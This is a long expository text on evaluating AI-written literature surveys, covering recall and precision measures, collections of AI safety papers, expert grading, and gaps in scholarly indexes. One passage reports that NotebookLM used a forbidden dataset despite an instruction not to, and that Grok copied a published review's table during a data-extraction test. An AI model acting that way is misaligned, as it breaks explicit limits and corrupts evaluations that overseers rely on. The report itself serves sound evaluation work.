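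Precision can't reach 100% when the expert list is shorter than the survey's bibliography. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework with Hierarchical Citation Graph for Automated Survey Generation* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2025) describes SurveyG, a system that writes surveys citing 300 papers each. Experts listed 30 to 50 essential papers for each topic. Even a survey that cited all 50 would have a precision of 17% against that list.

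An evaluator can avoid both ceilings by making the two lists equally long. In the retrieval tests for *SurveyGen*, Bao, Nayeem and colleagues (2025) had their system select as many papers as the matching human survey cited. If the survey is already finished, the evaluator can only report both lengths and the highest score possible at those lengths.

### When a survey may leave works out

Systematic reviewers commit to including every study that meets their criteria, so leaving one out is an error by their own standard. Survey authors usually make no such commitment. If twelve papers report much the same finding, they can reasonably discuss only two. Bao, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) go further in *SurveyAgent-HKA*, arguing that including relevant but less important papers weakens a survey.

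This makes recall on key studies the fairer measure for most surveys. A key study is one whose absence would change what a reader concludes about the survey's question. The Spanish plume benchmark comes close to this distinction because the human reviewers sorted its 102 articles by how they used the term. Four were specifically about the plume, 14 made it an integral part of their argument, and 84 mentioned it in passing. Al Kalbani and colleagues call the first 18 substantial. They also gave all 102 articles to NotebookLM, a Google assistant that answers questions from uploaded documents.

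| | Articles cited | Recall on all 102 | Substantial articles cited | Expected from a random choice | Substantial share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 27 | 26% | 13 of 18 (72%) | 4.8 | 48% |
| NotebookLM | 41 | 40% | 16 of 18 (89%) | 7.2 | 39% |
| Claude Code | 79 | 77% | 18 of 18 (100%) | 13.9 | 23% |

Measured against the full list, Codex appears to have missed three-quarters of the literature, but it cited 13 of the 18 most important articles. Claude Code cited all 18, but it cited so much of the collection that a random selection of the same size would have included about 14 of them. A report of key-study recall should therefore also give the length of the bibliography, since a writer can score 100% by citing everything.

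Two experts scored the three syntheses without knowing which tool had written each. The benchmark review's lead author ranked Claude Code first and Codex last. The other expert, who had no part in that review, put Codex first by a small margin. Neither kind of recall predicted both experts' judgments, and the number of articles cited was a poor guide to quality.

A recall score for key studies can still hide which kinds of studies a tool misses. All three tools cited the four articles specifically about the plume, so testing on those four alone would not have distinguished the tools. Of the other 14 articles, Codex cited seven of the eight published before 2020 but only two of the six published later. In a field where most work is recent, an evaluator would want to calculate key-study recall separately by publication year.

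Someone also has to decide which studies are key, and the models did this badly. When the three tools classified the 102 articles themselves, they recognised all 18 substantial ones, but each also classed 34 to 66 of the passing mentions as substantial. Codex's list of key studies would have had 84 entries instead of 18.

Full recall is the right measure when a survey makes a claim about the whole literature, such as that nobody has tested a certain safeguard or that most studies find a certain effect. These claims depend on studies the survey may never cite, and one overlooked paper can make the first claim false. Full recall is also the right measure for any survey that states its inclusion criteria and says it applied them throughout.

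### Precision and the works nobody listed

SurveyGen says that earlier tests of survey-writing systems mostly reported recall alone, and argues that this overstates performance. In its example, a model finds eight of the ten works that a human survey cites and adds more than 20 irrelevant ones, which gives it 80% recall but less than 29% precision. SurveyGen therefore reports both measures, counting a reference as a match when its text is at least 95% similar to one in the human bibliography.

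Their tests used 120 highly cited surveys from biology, medicine, psychology and computer science. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writing from memory, had 11.8% precision and 5.8% recall. When a program first retrieved papers with abstracts similar to the topic, recall rose only to 6.9% and precision fell to 5.2%. The team's method adds papers that the retrieved ones often cite, then ranks the candidates partly by citation count and the standing of their authors and journals. It reached 15.9% precision and 17.7% recall. The models date from early 2025 and have since been replaced.

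Most of that gain came from favouring well-known papers. Without the ranking by academic impact, the F1 score fell from 16.7% to 9.0%. Human surveys also favour well-known papers, so a system that does the same will score higher on a benchmark made from their bibliographies, whether or not those papers are the most useful for the question.

The argument for precision also assumes that works missing from the human list are irrelevant. Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, tested something close to that assumption. For each of eight research projects, a researcher who worked on the topic chose up to 50 of the most important references, for a total of 194 across the projects. Other participants gave three AI tools from mid-2025 a short description of each project and asked for up to 50 papers. The researchers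 then judged whether each suggested paper was relevant.

| | ChatGPT-4o | ChatGPT Deep Research | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| References suggested | 219 | 157 | 325 |
| Also chosen by the researchers | 17 | 18 | 11 |
| Overlap | 4.3% | 5.4% | 2.2% |
| Recall | 8.8% | 9.3% | 5.7% |
| Precision against the researchers' lists | 7.8% | 11.5% | 3.4% |
| Precision by the researchers' judgement | 62% | 87% | 52% |

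Hell and colleagues summarise the result as an overlap of less than 6%. This is the number of shared references divided by the number of distinct references in the two lists, so it is lower than recall. Two lists of 50 works that share 25 have a recall of 50% but an overlap of 33%. The last four rows of the table follow from the published counts. Even the recall figures are probably too low, because a reference counted as shared only if the researcher and the tool also put it in the same category, such as "recent" or "highly cited".

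The bottom two rows differ far more. Almost nine in ten of Deep Research's suggestions were wrong when checked against the researchers' lists, but the researchers themselves judged almost nine in ten to be relevant. Adding the 119 relevant papers that only Deep Research suggested would expand the benchmark to 313 works, of which the researchers would have found 62% and the tool 44%. This calculation favours the tool, because "relevant" is a lower bar than "among the most important", but it shows how much the results depend on one person's selection.

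The tools mostly chose papers that matched a project's keywords, while the researchers also chose foundational work and papers from neighbouring fields. Hell and colleagues tried a newer model, ChatGPT Pro 5.5 (released in 2026), on only one project. It got the details of every reference right, but only four of its references matched the researcher's, the same number as for ChatGPT-4o.

Similarly, Lin and colleagues asked experts to assess 100 papers that their system had retrieved but the human surveys had not cited, and the experts judged 90 of them valid. Precision against a human bibliography is therefore better read as a measure of agreement with that bibliography. To find out how many citations are irrelevant, an evaluator has to read a sample of the works that the bibliography doesn't list.

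### Two measures called citation recall

Papers on survey-writing systems often report a score called "citation recall". Some use the name for survey recall, and others for the claim-support rate:

Survey recall = works on the benchmark list that the survey cites / all works on the benchmark list

Claim-support rate = checked claims that their cited sources support / all claims checked

A survey can score high on claim-support rate and low on survey recall, or the reverse. A one-sentence survey with one accurate citation has a claim-support rate of 100% and a survey recall close to zero. A survey that cites every work on the list but misdescribes them all has a survey recall of 100% and a claim-support rate of zero.

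SurveyG's citation recall of 91.4% is the share of its claims that valid references support, according to the appendix of Nguyen and colleagues' paper. They sampled 100 pairs of claims and citations from each survey and had a language model trained to compare statements decide whether the source supported the claim. The score cannot show how many studies SurveyG missed, because the calculation doesn't use a list of works the survey should have cited. The paper's main text nevertheless presents it as evidence that the system identifies the relevant literature well and covers it comprehensively. The accompanying precision of 77.8% fits the appendix's definition, since precision against the experts' list of essential papers could not have exceeded 17%.

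*SurveyEval* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name, citation recall, for the share of a human survey's references that the generated survey also cites. A system called ScienceOne scored 90.6% on that measure, so ScienceOne and SurveyG both have a citation recall of 91% when rounded to whole numbers. About nine in 100 of SurveyG's checked claims lacked support, whereas ScienceOne missed about nine in 100 of the human survey's references.

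| | Name of the score | What it counts | Result for the best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues (SurveyGen) | Recall | Human survey's references | 17.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Citation recall | Human survey's references | 90.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | Coverage | Human survey's references | 41.0% |
| Lin and colleagues | Citation recall | Claims | 85.6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Citation recall | Claims | 91.4% |

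Lin and colleagues measured both coverage and claim support on the same ten topics, though they calculated coverage from the papers retrieved rather than the final bibliographies. Their system supported 86% of its claims but found only 41% of the human surveys' references. Of the three older survey-writing systems they tested, SurveyForge had the highest coverage (10.5%) and the lowest claim support (18%).

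Even scores of the same kind are hard to compare between papers. SurveyForge supported 88% of its claims in the test by Nguyen and colleagues, compared with 18% in another paper's test. The topics were different, and the checkers may have differed in strictness, but the gap is too wide to treat either number as a property of the system.

"Precision" also has more than one meaning. In *SurveyGen* it is the share of a survey's references that a human survey also cites. For SurveyG it is the share of cited references that support the claims attached to them. *Large Language Models for Automated Literature Review* (2024) reports a precision of 51.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model since replaced, and Al Kalbani and colleagues describe this as the share of generated references that matched a real article. The SurveyGen team calls a similar check "accuracy", and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.8% on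 it, three times its precision in the same test.

ScienceOne's 90.6% is also far above every other survey recall result in the table. The system may be better at finding papers, but it could also have found the human survey and copied its references. Zhao and colleagues gave each system the survey's exact title as its query, and all the systems could search the web. They do not report blocking access to the survey.

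In other tests, AI systems have used the published review or its data. When Sollini and colleagues asked Grok to extract data from the 18 articles, it found their published review online and presented the table from it. NotebookLM used the public dataset behind the Spanish plume review despite an instruction not to, and Al Kalbani and colleagues excluded that search from their scores. An evaluator who takes a benchmark list from a published survey has to prevent the system under test from opening that survey, or check afterwards whether it did.

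## Deciding what the survey should have cited

An evaluator could take the benchmark list from a published survey or from one of several collections that researchers have made of hundreds or thousands of AI safety papers. These collections differ so much in where their makers looked and what they counted as safety that the choice of collection can determine whether a survey scores well.

### Existing collections of AI safety papers

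For their systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed work, *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large indexes, Scopus and Web of Science, for records that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search closed on 1 November 2023. They had 2,666 records after removing duplicates, and added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 after dropping papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no safety motive or applied only to one narrow domain.

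Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the 383 papers into eight types of risk. The largest group was noise and outliers, which covers problems such as mislabelled training data and corrupted inputs. The smallest was undesirable behaviour, which includes AI systems that resist correction and arguments about existential risk. The search terms probably explain part of this difference, because "robust" is a common word in ordinary machine learning papers. The focus on peer-reviewed papers probably explains part of it too. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh included only a few influential preprints and no forum discussions, and they warn that this leaves out a significant part of the field.

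The same two researchers later built a larger collection to compare AI safety with AI ethics. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), they kept the 383 papers and added 1,397 from the websites of 35 organisations and from individual researchers, with a cut-off of 9 July 2025. They compared the resulting 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 papers from two AI ethics conferences. The most common risk in the larger safety collection was poor specification, such as unsuitable modelling choices and misleading benchmarks, whereas in the earlier collection it was noise. They also changed how they labelled risks, so the new papers may not explain the whole shift. They left out blog posts and acknowledge that choosing organisations by hand may have biased the selection.

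The figure of 2,328 safety works used in the previous section counts only conference papers. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at three large machine learning conferences (ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026, and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025). It assigned each paper to one of four classes: safety of advanced AI, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class. The largest groups in that class were interpretability, which studies how models work internally, with 657 papers, and alignment training, with 457.

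Only about 600 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers with a retrievable full text had a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder, so a list built from the websites of such organisations could miss most of what the conferences publish. But the conferences accepted only two papers on AI welfare and nine on control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its overseers. A list on either subject would have to draw on the forum posts and laboratory reports that the next section covers.

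The largest of the recent collections, described in the forum post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, was built by following citations. Its author asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, for as many safety papers and lists of safety papers as it could find, which gave about 350 papers. The author then gathered roughly 8,000 papers that cite at least three of them, and Claude read the 3,000 or so that it confidently judged to be about safety. The database now holds nearly 4,000 papers. Its author notes that it under-represents blog posts and other work without an arXiv version, and that it leans towards the subjects of the original 350. A good paper from a group that cites other literature may cite fewer than three of those 350 and so be missed.

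Grouping papers by citations can also bring in a lot of unrelated work. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) searched a map of papers grouped by citation links for groups concerned with robustness, interpretability or reward learning, in which a system learns what people want instead of receiving a fixed objective. They ended with eight groups containing 15,197 papers, several times as many as any of the newer collections. From random samples of titles and abstracts, they estimated that between 79% and 96% of the papers in each of the five robustness and interpretability groups were relevant. Given the size of each group, this implies that about 1,300 of the 11,158 papers in those five groups were irrelevant. They also found that relevant papers can end up in other groups. An update to the map dissolved the original groups before the study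 came out.

Two further collections cover much the same conferences and years but define safety differently. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, filtered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences by keyword and then with a language model, keeping 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords. Their definition of safety includes robustness and explainability in general. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences and counted as safety only work on highly capable systems and on threats such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A language model's first pass, which kept doubtful cases, found 3,172 safety papers. A stricter second pass removed almost a third of these, in which safety was only a side issue, leaving 2,182.

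| Collection | Where the papers came from | What counted as safety | Safety papers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, review | Web of Science, Scopus, citation searching | Broad, including noise and outliers | 383 | To November 2023 |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, larger collection | The review, 35 organisations, individual researchers | Same criteria as the review | 1,780 | To July 2025 |
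| Classification of three conferences | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | Advanced AI and misalignment | 2,328 | 2019 to 2026, before NeurIPS 2026 |
| Claude-built database | Papers citing at least three of about 350 | Claude's judgement | Nearly 4,000 | Since 2020 |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences | Broad, including robustness and explainability | 2,874 | 2020 to 2025 |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences | Highly capable systems and catastrophic risk | 2,182 | 2020 to 2025 |
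| Toner and Acharya | Groups of papers linked by citations | Robustness, interpretability, reward learning | 15,197, some irrelevant | To 2021 |

### One survey, two scores

Suppose someone asks a language model for a survey on the question "How can developers make AI models robust?" The survey cites 40 works. Thirty are about classifiers given noisy or unfamiliar data, and ten are about attacks on language models. An evaluator then draws two benchmark lists of 50 works on robustness, each from a different collection.

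The 2025 review is rich in papers on noise and outliers, and its search closed before most of the research on attacking chatbots appeared. The three-conference classification has a separate class for reliability, which probably holds much of the work on noise. Its safety class has 298 papers on adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to cause failure, and 286 on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. With invented but plausible counts, the scores might look like this:

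| | List from the review | List from the conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Works on the list | 50 | 50 |
| Listed works that the survey cites | 22 | 8 |
| Survey recall | 44% | 16% |
| Precision | 55% | 20% |

The lists are equally long, so length cannot explain the difference. Each list fits a slightly different question, and the survey writer's instructions do not make clear which question the reader meant.

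Existing lists of AI safety papers can disagree widely about what counts as safety. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers with Roytburg and Miller's collection, which classed 1,882 of them as safety. In their first pass, Silva and Oduro classed only 27% of those 1,882 as safety, with 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. A survey that cited 100 of the 1,882 papers at random would have a precision of 100% against Roytburg and Miller's list and about 27% against Silva and Oduro's. The disagreement over safety seems to come mostly from different definitions, since both studies used language models to classify titles and abstracts, and they agreed on 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as ethics.

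Silva and Oduro call the definition of AI safety a design choice, and they chose a narrow one because it matches the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. They argue that safety research neglects racial harm, so they needed a definition that reflects what those companies act on. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wanted to show that safety covers much more than existential risk, so they used a broader definition. Both definitions are reasonable for their purpose, but neither was written to fit a survey's question.

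Several papers in Silva and Oduro's data found that toxicity filters and alignment training harm some users, especially speakers of African American English. Their authors presented the work as ethics, so Silva and Oduro's safety class contains none of these papers. A survey on the side effects of safety training should cite them, but they would count as false positives if the benchmark list came from the safety class. An evaluator should therefore use these collections to find candidate papers, and judge their relevance by the survey's question.

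### Using a human survey's references

Most automatic tests use the references of a survey that people wrote. *ReportBench* (2025) draws on 678 peer-reviewed surveys posted to arXiv since 2020 and treats the works cited in their main text as a gold standard. *SurGE* (2025) uses 205 computer science surveys from 2020 to 2024, all of which had at least 20 citations and were judged usable by two annotators. Peer review and the annotators' judgments are some evidence of a survey's quality, but they don't establish that it cited every important work or that every work it cited was relevant.

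Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, tested reference lists directly. They used 250 computer science preprints from June 2025, which was after the training data of every model in the study ended. The set, RollingEval-Jun25, was not limited to surveys. In the first part of the study, a program tried to find the works each preprint had cited. A language model wrote keyword queries for three scholarly indexes. The program then collected the references of the papers it found, repeated this for up to three steps, and ranked everything it had collected.

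Keyword search alone levelled off at about 15% recall. Following references raised recall above 80%, but only among the first 10,000 candidates for each preprint. The analysis included an average of 37 references per preprint, so only about three in every 1,000 of those candidates were works the preprint cited. The best ranking method placed 22% of the cited works in its top 100 and 52% in its top 1,000. Following references is therefore a good way to collect candidates, but someone still has to sort them. The program could also read the finished preprint with its citations removed, which an evaluator can't do, so a search that starts from a one-line question would probably find less.

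The second part was a test of whether the human references were a sound target. A single language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each preprint with the title and abstract of one cited work and graded the work's relevance from 0 to 5. A grade of 3, for substantial coverage of the same subject, counted as moderately relevant. The model also graded equally long lists from the ranking methods. One method compared embeddings, which are numerical representations of the texts, from a model called Qwen3. Another had a language model argue for and against citing each paper, and a third combined the two.

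| Source of the references | Moderately relevant or better | Shares an author with the preprint | Shares an author or links two past co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 51.4% | 5.1% | 12.2% |
| Both ranking methods combined | 87.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3 embeddings | 86.0% | 2.1% | 7.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 62.1% | 1.5% | 5.8% |
| Keyword search alone | 2.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% |

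Only about half of the human references passed, compared with 86% to 88% for the two best ranking methods. If 51 of the 100 references in a human survey were relevant, a generated survey that cited only those 51 would have a recall of 51% on a benchmark made from that bibliography. The 49 irrelevant references would be counted as omissions.

Sahu and colleagues also report that people cite direct collaborators 2.5 times as often as the best ranking methods do. They count any work that shares at least one author with the preprint, so the figure includes people citing their own papers. When they add works by past co-authors, the ratio falls to about 1.6. Favouring colleagues does not explain the low relevance grades, because works that shared an author with the preprint scored slightly higher on average, at 56 out of 100 compared with 51 for human references overall.

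The low grades have more to do with people citing works for reasons other than their subject. The human references graded 0 or 1 included PyTorch (a software library for building neural networks), the Adam training algorithm and the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures. A paper on the long-term risks of language models cited PyTorch, and the judge correctly noted that PyTorch's abstract has nothing to do with safety. Most of the references that failed were closer to the subject than these. The judge gave 38% of all human references a grade of 2, which is for works that treat the subject as a secondary matter. If those had counted as relevant, about 90% of the human references would have passed, compared with at least 98% for the two best ranking methods. The gap would have shrunk from about 35 points to between eight and ten.

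The test also favours the ranking methods. Both they and the judge compare a preprint's text with a candidate's title and abstract, so a method that is good at finding similar texts will earn high grades. Sahu and colleagues did not check the judge against human ratings or show it the sentence in which the preprint cited a work. They studied only computer science and counted only references on arXiv, which leaves out books, many journal articles and most grey literature.

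Human reference lists also contain information that abstracts do not. Sahu and colleagues say the lists capture foundational work, tools and how one method grew out of another. An author who knows a field may cite an older paper because a later idea came from it, even if the two abstracts have no words in common. Such citations matter in a survey that explains how a line of research developed. A survey also has less reason than an experimental paper to cite the software its authors used, so the share of off-topic references may be lower in human surveys than in these preprints. A human bibliography is therefore a useful source of candidate references, but its entries need to be checked before it can serve as an answer key.

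### Fixing the question and pooling sources

A better list starts with a written question, specific enough that two people would mostly agree on which works answer it. "AI safety" is too vague, as the collections above show. "Which methods detect deception by language models, and how well do they work?" is much easier to apply. The evaluator should write the question and eligibility criteria before reading the survey, using the same wording as the request that the survey answers. Changing the question later could exclude works that the survey missed, so that they no longer count as omissions.

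The list also needs a start date and a cut-off. The cut-off should be the last day the survey writer could have searched, since no writer can cite work that did not yet exist. A survey of recent methods would look poor against the 2025 review simply because about nine in ten of the papers in the three-conference classification date from 2024 or later. A later section covers which date to use for a preprint that changed after it was posted.

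The next step is to gather candidate papers from several sources, because every search method misses some papers. Roytburg and Miller tested their 114 safety keywords on 75 papers they had hand-labelled as safety research, and the keywords matched 68 (91%). This figure is probably too high, because the 75 papers came from the same surveys that had supplied the keywords. The keywords also matched 41% of the unrelated papers, so the team needed a second filter.

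*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares keywords with citations more directly, by checking collections of papers against the references of respected surveys. For research on code generation, filtering on the keyword "code generation" found only a small fraction of those references, far fewer than following citations did. Much of the work that a field builds on does not use the field's name. Following citations worked less well for new papers, and coverage was lowest for automated research, the area whose surveys cited the most papers from 2026. A preprint posted a few weeks before the collection closed may not yet be cited or listed in a subject index, and then neither method can find it.

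Reviewers who combine database and citation searching can still miss important works. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews research on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Its database and citation searches led to 112 studies. A targeted search then added seven that the first two had missed, because some used older vocabulary and others were not in the databases. These seven made up only 6% of the combined total, but the review describes them as influential or foundational. An evaluator who built the benchmark list from the first two searches alone would have marked all seven as wrong if the survey under test had cited them.

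A reasonable pool for AI safety would combine a database search, the safety papers from the large conferences, citation searching in both directions, the references of several human-written surveys, and suggestions from people who work on the question. *The Guardrail*, a website that uses a language model to tag new arXiv papers on safety every day, could help with recent preprints. Forum posts and laboratory reports need their own search. The evaluator should merge different versions of the same work and record every source that supplied it, so that the records can later be used to estimate how many works all of the sources missed.

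The pool may contain thousands of works, too many for experts to read. SurGE's annotators spent an average of ten minutes on each paper deciding whether it was usable. At that rate, grading 300 works would take each expert 50 hours. A language model can do the first screening if its instructions tell it to keep anything doubtful, as in Silva and Oduro's first pass. Someone should read a random sample of the works it discards, because any relevant work among them will never reach the experts.

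### Grading the works

Two experts then independently grade each remaining work as key (as defined earlier), relevant or marginal. A relevant work bears on the question, but the reader would reach the same conclusion without it. A marginal work touches on the subject or supplies background.

In a survey of whether a method works, the first paper to show the method failing would be key. A later paper reporting the same failure on a similar model would usually be relevant, and one that only mentions the failure in its introduction would be marginal. Citations for software and training algorithms would normally be marginal too. A foundational paper might be marginal in a survey of current evidence but key in a history of the idea, which is another reason to settle the survey's question first.

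The experts should not see the survey before they finish. If they knew which works it cited, they might look harder for reasons to call those works relevant and overlook whatever the survey overlooked. For their larger collection, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh put the papers in random order and reshuffled the list of categories for each one, so that the order could not influence the labels. The experts could easily do the same. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had only one annotator, however, who saw only titles and abstracts. An abstract is often enough to rule a work out, but the experts should open the full text before they call a work key, because its effect on the conclusion may depend on a result the abstract leaves out.

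The evaluator should report how often the experts agreed. The simple percentage can mislead when one grade is very common, since two people who mark nearly everything as marginal will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Suppose two experts grade 200 works as follows:

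| | Second expert: key | Second expert: relevant | Second expert: marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert: key | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| First expert: relevant | 8 | 70 | 16 |
| First expert: marginal | 0 | 14 | 70 |

The two experts gave the same grade to 156 works, or 78%. Given how often each expert used each grade, chance alone would produce 41% agreement, so kappa is 0.63, which counts as substantial agreement on a common scale that Silva and Oduro use. But the experts called 30 works key between them and agreed on only 16 of those. A survey that cited 14 of those 16 and four of the other 14 would have a key-study recall of 88% on the stricter list of 16 and 60% on the more inclusive list of 30. The experts should discuss the works they disagree on, with a third person settling any remaining disagreements, and the evaluator should publish the score on the stricter, the more inclusive and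 the agreed lists.

Published agreement figures need checking. Roytburg and Miller had two annotators review 120 of their language model's decisions. They report agreement on 111 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.925. But 111 divided by 120 is 0.925, so the figure appears to be the raw proportion of agreement, and the real kappa was probably lower.

Judging how important a work is seems to be harder than judging whether it belongs at all. Silva and Oduro ran a second language model on samples of the same papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged in safety or ethics, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was a main goal of the paper or only a side note, but kappa was just 0.46 because most papers passed the test. Kappa can be unduly low when one answer dominates, and Gwet's AC1, a measure designed for such cases, gave 0.79. People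 may do better than two models reading abstracts. Still, an evaluator should expect the distinction between key and relevant works to be the least reliable part of the list, and should let the experts practice making it before they start.

### Works that the survey found and the list lacks

After scoring the survey against the finished list, the evaluator should review the cited works that are not on the list. Some will be irrelevant or invented, but others will be relevant works that the list missed, like most of the unlisted papers that Deep Research suggested in the physics test.

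The same two experts should grade these works by the same definitions. The evaluator can hide which works came from the survey by mixing in some that the experts graded earlier and some new ones from the pool. The repeated works also show whether the experts have become stricter or more lenient. Any new work they grade as key goes on the list.

This correction creates a new bias, because it adds only key studies that the survey cites. Suppose the list has 40 key studies and the survey cites 28 of them, for a recall of 70%. If five of its other citations turn out to be key, its recall rises to 33 out of 45, or 73%. A second survey that cites 29 of the original 40 and none of the five new ones drops from 72.5% to 64%. It now ranks below the first survey, even though nobody has graded the works that it alone found. An evaluator who compares surveys has to grade the unlisted citations of all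 of them before changing the list, and should report the scores from before and after the change.

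## Forum posts, laboratory reports and system cards

A benchmark list assembled from databases and conference proceedings will contain few forum posts, laboratory reports or system cards, although some safety research appears nowhere else. Many survey-writing systems search the same databases. If the survey and the list both leave out this grey literature, recall looks high because nobody has counted the omissions.

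### How much research appears outside papers

Alignment research, a large part of AI safety, tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) counted the field's output by source. The collection contained 707 arXiv papers, 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum (a curated discussion site for researchers), 1,326 items from blogs and personal websites, 582 wiki entries, 494 transcripts of talks and interviews, 420 newsletter summaries, 372 manuscripts that were not on arXiv, and 23 books. ArXiv papers made up only 12% of the total.

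These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, and the ratio of three forum posts to one arXiv paper was doubtful even then. The number of arXiv papers in the collection fell sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept increasing, so Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had missed recent papers. They trained a program to recognise alignment papers and ran it on arXiv's AI section, where it picked out another 4,621. Adding those would give 5,328 arXiv papers, or 2.5 for every forum post. But many of the added papers may not be about alignment, because when the program was given one alignment paper and one other AI paper, it scored the alignment paper higher only about 75% of the time.

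Kirchner and colleagues sorted the articles into five groups by the similarity of their texts and found that theoretical work, including governance and the study of human values, appeared mostly on the forum, while applied work on agents and language models appeared mostly on arXiv. The largest group, with 988 articles, dealt with the conceptual and formal foundations of alignment. In the three-conference classification described earlier, the closest category has 27 of the 2,328 papers, and research on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, has five. A survey of theory could therefore omit most of its subject and still score well when checked against a list of conference papers.

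Newer counts are larger but combine all sources. An annual overview of technical safety research has about 800 links for 2025, compared with about 300 for 2024 and 200 for 2023. Its editors went through more than 3,000 links for 2025, from arXiv, the discussion site LessWrong, blogs, conferences and publication lists. They attribute the increase partly to a more thorough search. StampyAI, a volunteer group, maintains a successor to the 2022 dataset, which an evaluator could search for candidate works.

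### How two collections handled web content

Two volunteers built a database of research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI with very large effects on society. They aimed for near-complete coverage only of articles, books, white papers and other conventional formats that safety organisations had produced from 2016 to 2020, which came to about 360 items. The database also held about 570 items from areas it covered less completely, including older work, web content and research from other organisations. The volunteers admitted a blog or forum post only if it had become notable in the community, a threshold they called subjective. They left web content out of their main analysis because their coverage of it was too haphazard.

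The field seemed to be growing only when web content was counted. Across all organisations, the database has 92 conventional works on technical safety from 2019 and 82 from 2020. With web content included, the count rises from 125 in 2019 to 161 in 2020. Neither trend is reliable, since the selection of posts was uneven and a typical post is a smaller piece of research than a typical paper.

Coverage was also weak for researchers outside the safety organisations, because the volunteers found papers mainly by asking those organisations and by reading existing reviews. A reader noticed that the database contained a robustness paper with co-authors at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but lacked another from the same year by the same first author, which had no DeepMind co-author and four times as many citations. The volunteers replied that they had no easy way to track unaffiliated researchers.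 This gap could be worse for forum posts, which often have a single author and may not appear on any organisation's publication page.

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They checked the companies' websites and searched arXiv titles for keywords. They left out research that the companies had shared in forms other than papers, and acknowledge that this could be a significant limitation.

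The boundary was also hard to apply evenly. Delaney and colleagues counted Anthropic's "Circuits Updates", a series of informal research notes, because Anthropic's website listed them as papers. A company that called fewer of its notes papers would have seemed to publish less. The researchers found no papers on controlling untrusted models and one on model organisms, but a count of papers doesn't show how much the companies had published on either subject in other forms.

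### What the scholarly indexes contain

Survey tools and evaluators often rely on two free indexes, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. OpenAlex held 271.3 million works in November 2025 (Borrego and Urbano, 2025, *OpenAlex*). Its main sources are a discontinued Microsoft database and Crossref, where publishers register a permanent identifier, the DOI, for each article. Semantic Scholar had 205 million papers in January 2023 (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023, *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform*). It draws on more than 50 sources, including Crossref, arXiv, publishers and its own web crawler, and extracts each paper's bibliography from the PDF.

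A forum post usually has neither a DOI nor a PDF, so it is probably absent from both indexes. It is harder to predict whether laboratory reports and system cards are indexed, because many are PDFs that a crawler could find. An evaluator should check whether the survey tool's indexes include each grey work on the benchmark list, and record the result.

Following citations finds many papers that keyword searches miss, but in OpenAlex it would not find an unindexed forum post, even if 50 papers cited it. When OpenAlex creates a record for a paper, it drops references to documents that it does not index. Borrego and Urbano show an article with nine references, of which OpenAlex lists five. Three of the missing four are from the US Department of Education. Web of Science and Scopus, two subscription indexes, keep a basic entry for a cited document even if they don't index it.

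The contents of an index can also depend on a setting. In November 2025, OpenAlex added an expansion pack, *xpac*, with more than 190 million works from DataCite (another DOI registry) and thousands of institutional and subject repositories. The data for these works are generally of lower quality, so automated searches leave them out unless the user asks for them. Two survey tools that search OpenAlex may therefore cover very different collections, and only one of them may be able to find a report in a university repository.

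Even an indexed work is easy to overlook if people cite a different version of it. Most papers from Transformer Circuits, a website where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, also have an arXiv version. The Claude-built database described in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* included most of these papers, but initially missed two and had nothing from Distill, an online machine learning journal. A former member of the Anthropic team had suggested adding both sites. This commenter had overlooked the arXiv versions because those had almost no citations, and said that Transformer Circuits also had valuable monthly updates and many additional results on its web pages.

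### When the survey and the list miss the same works

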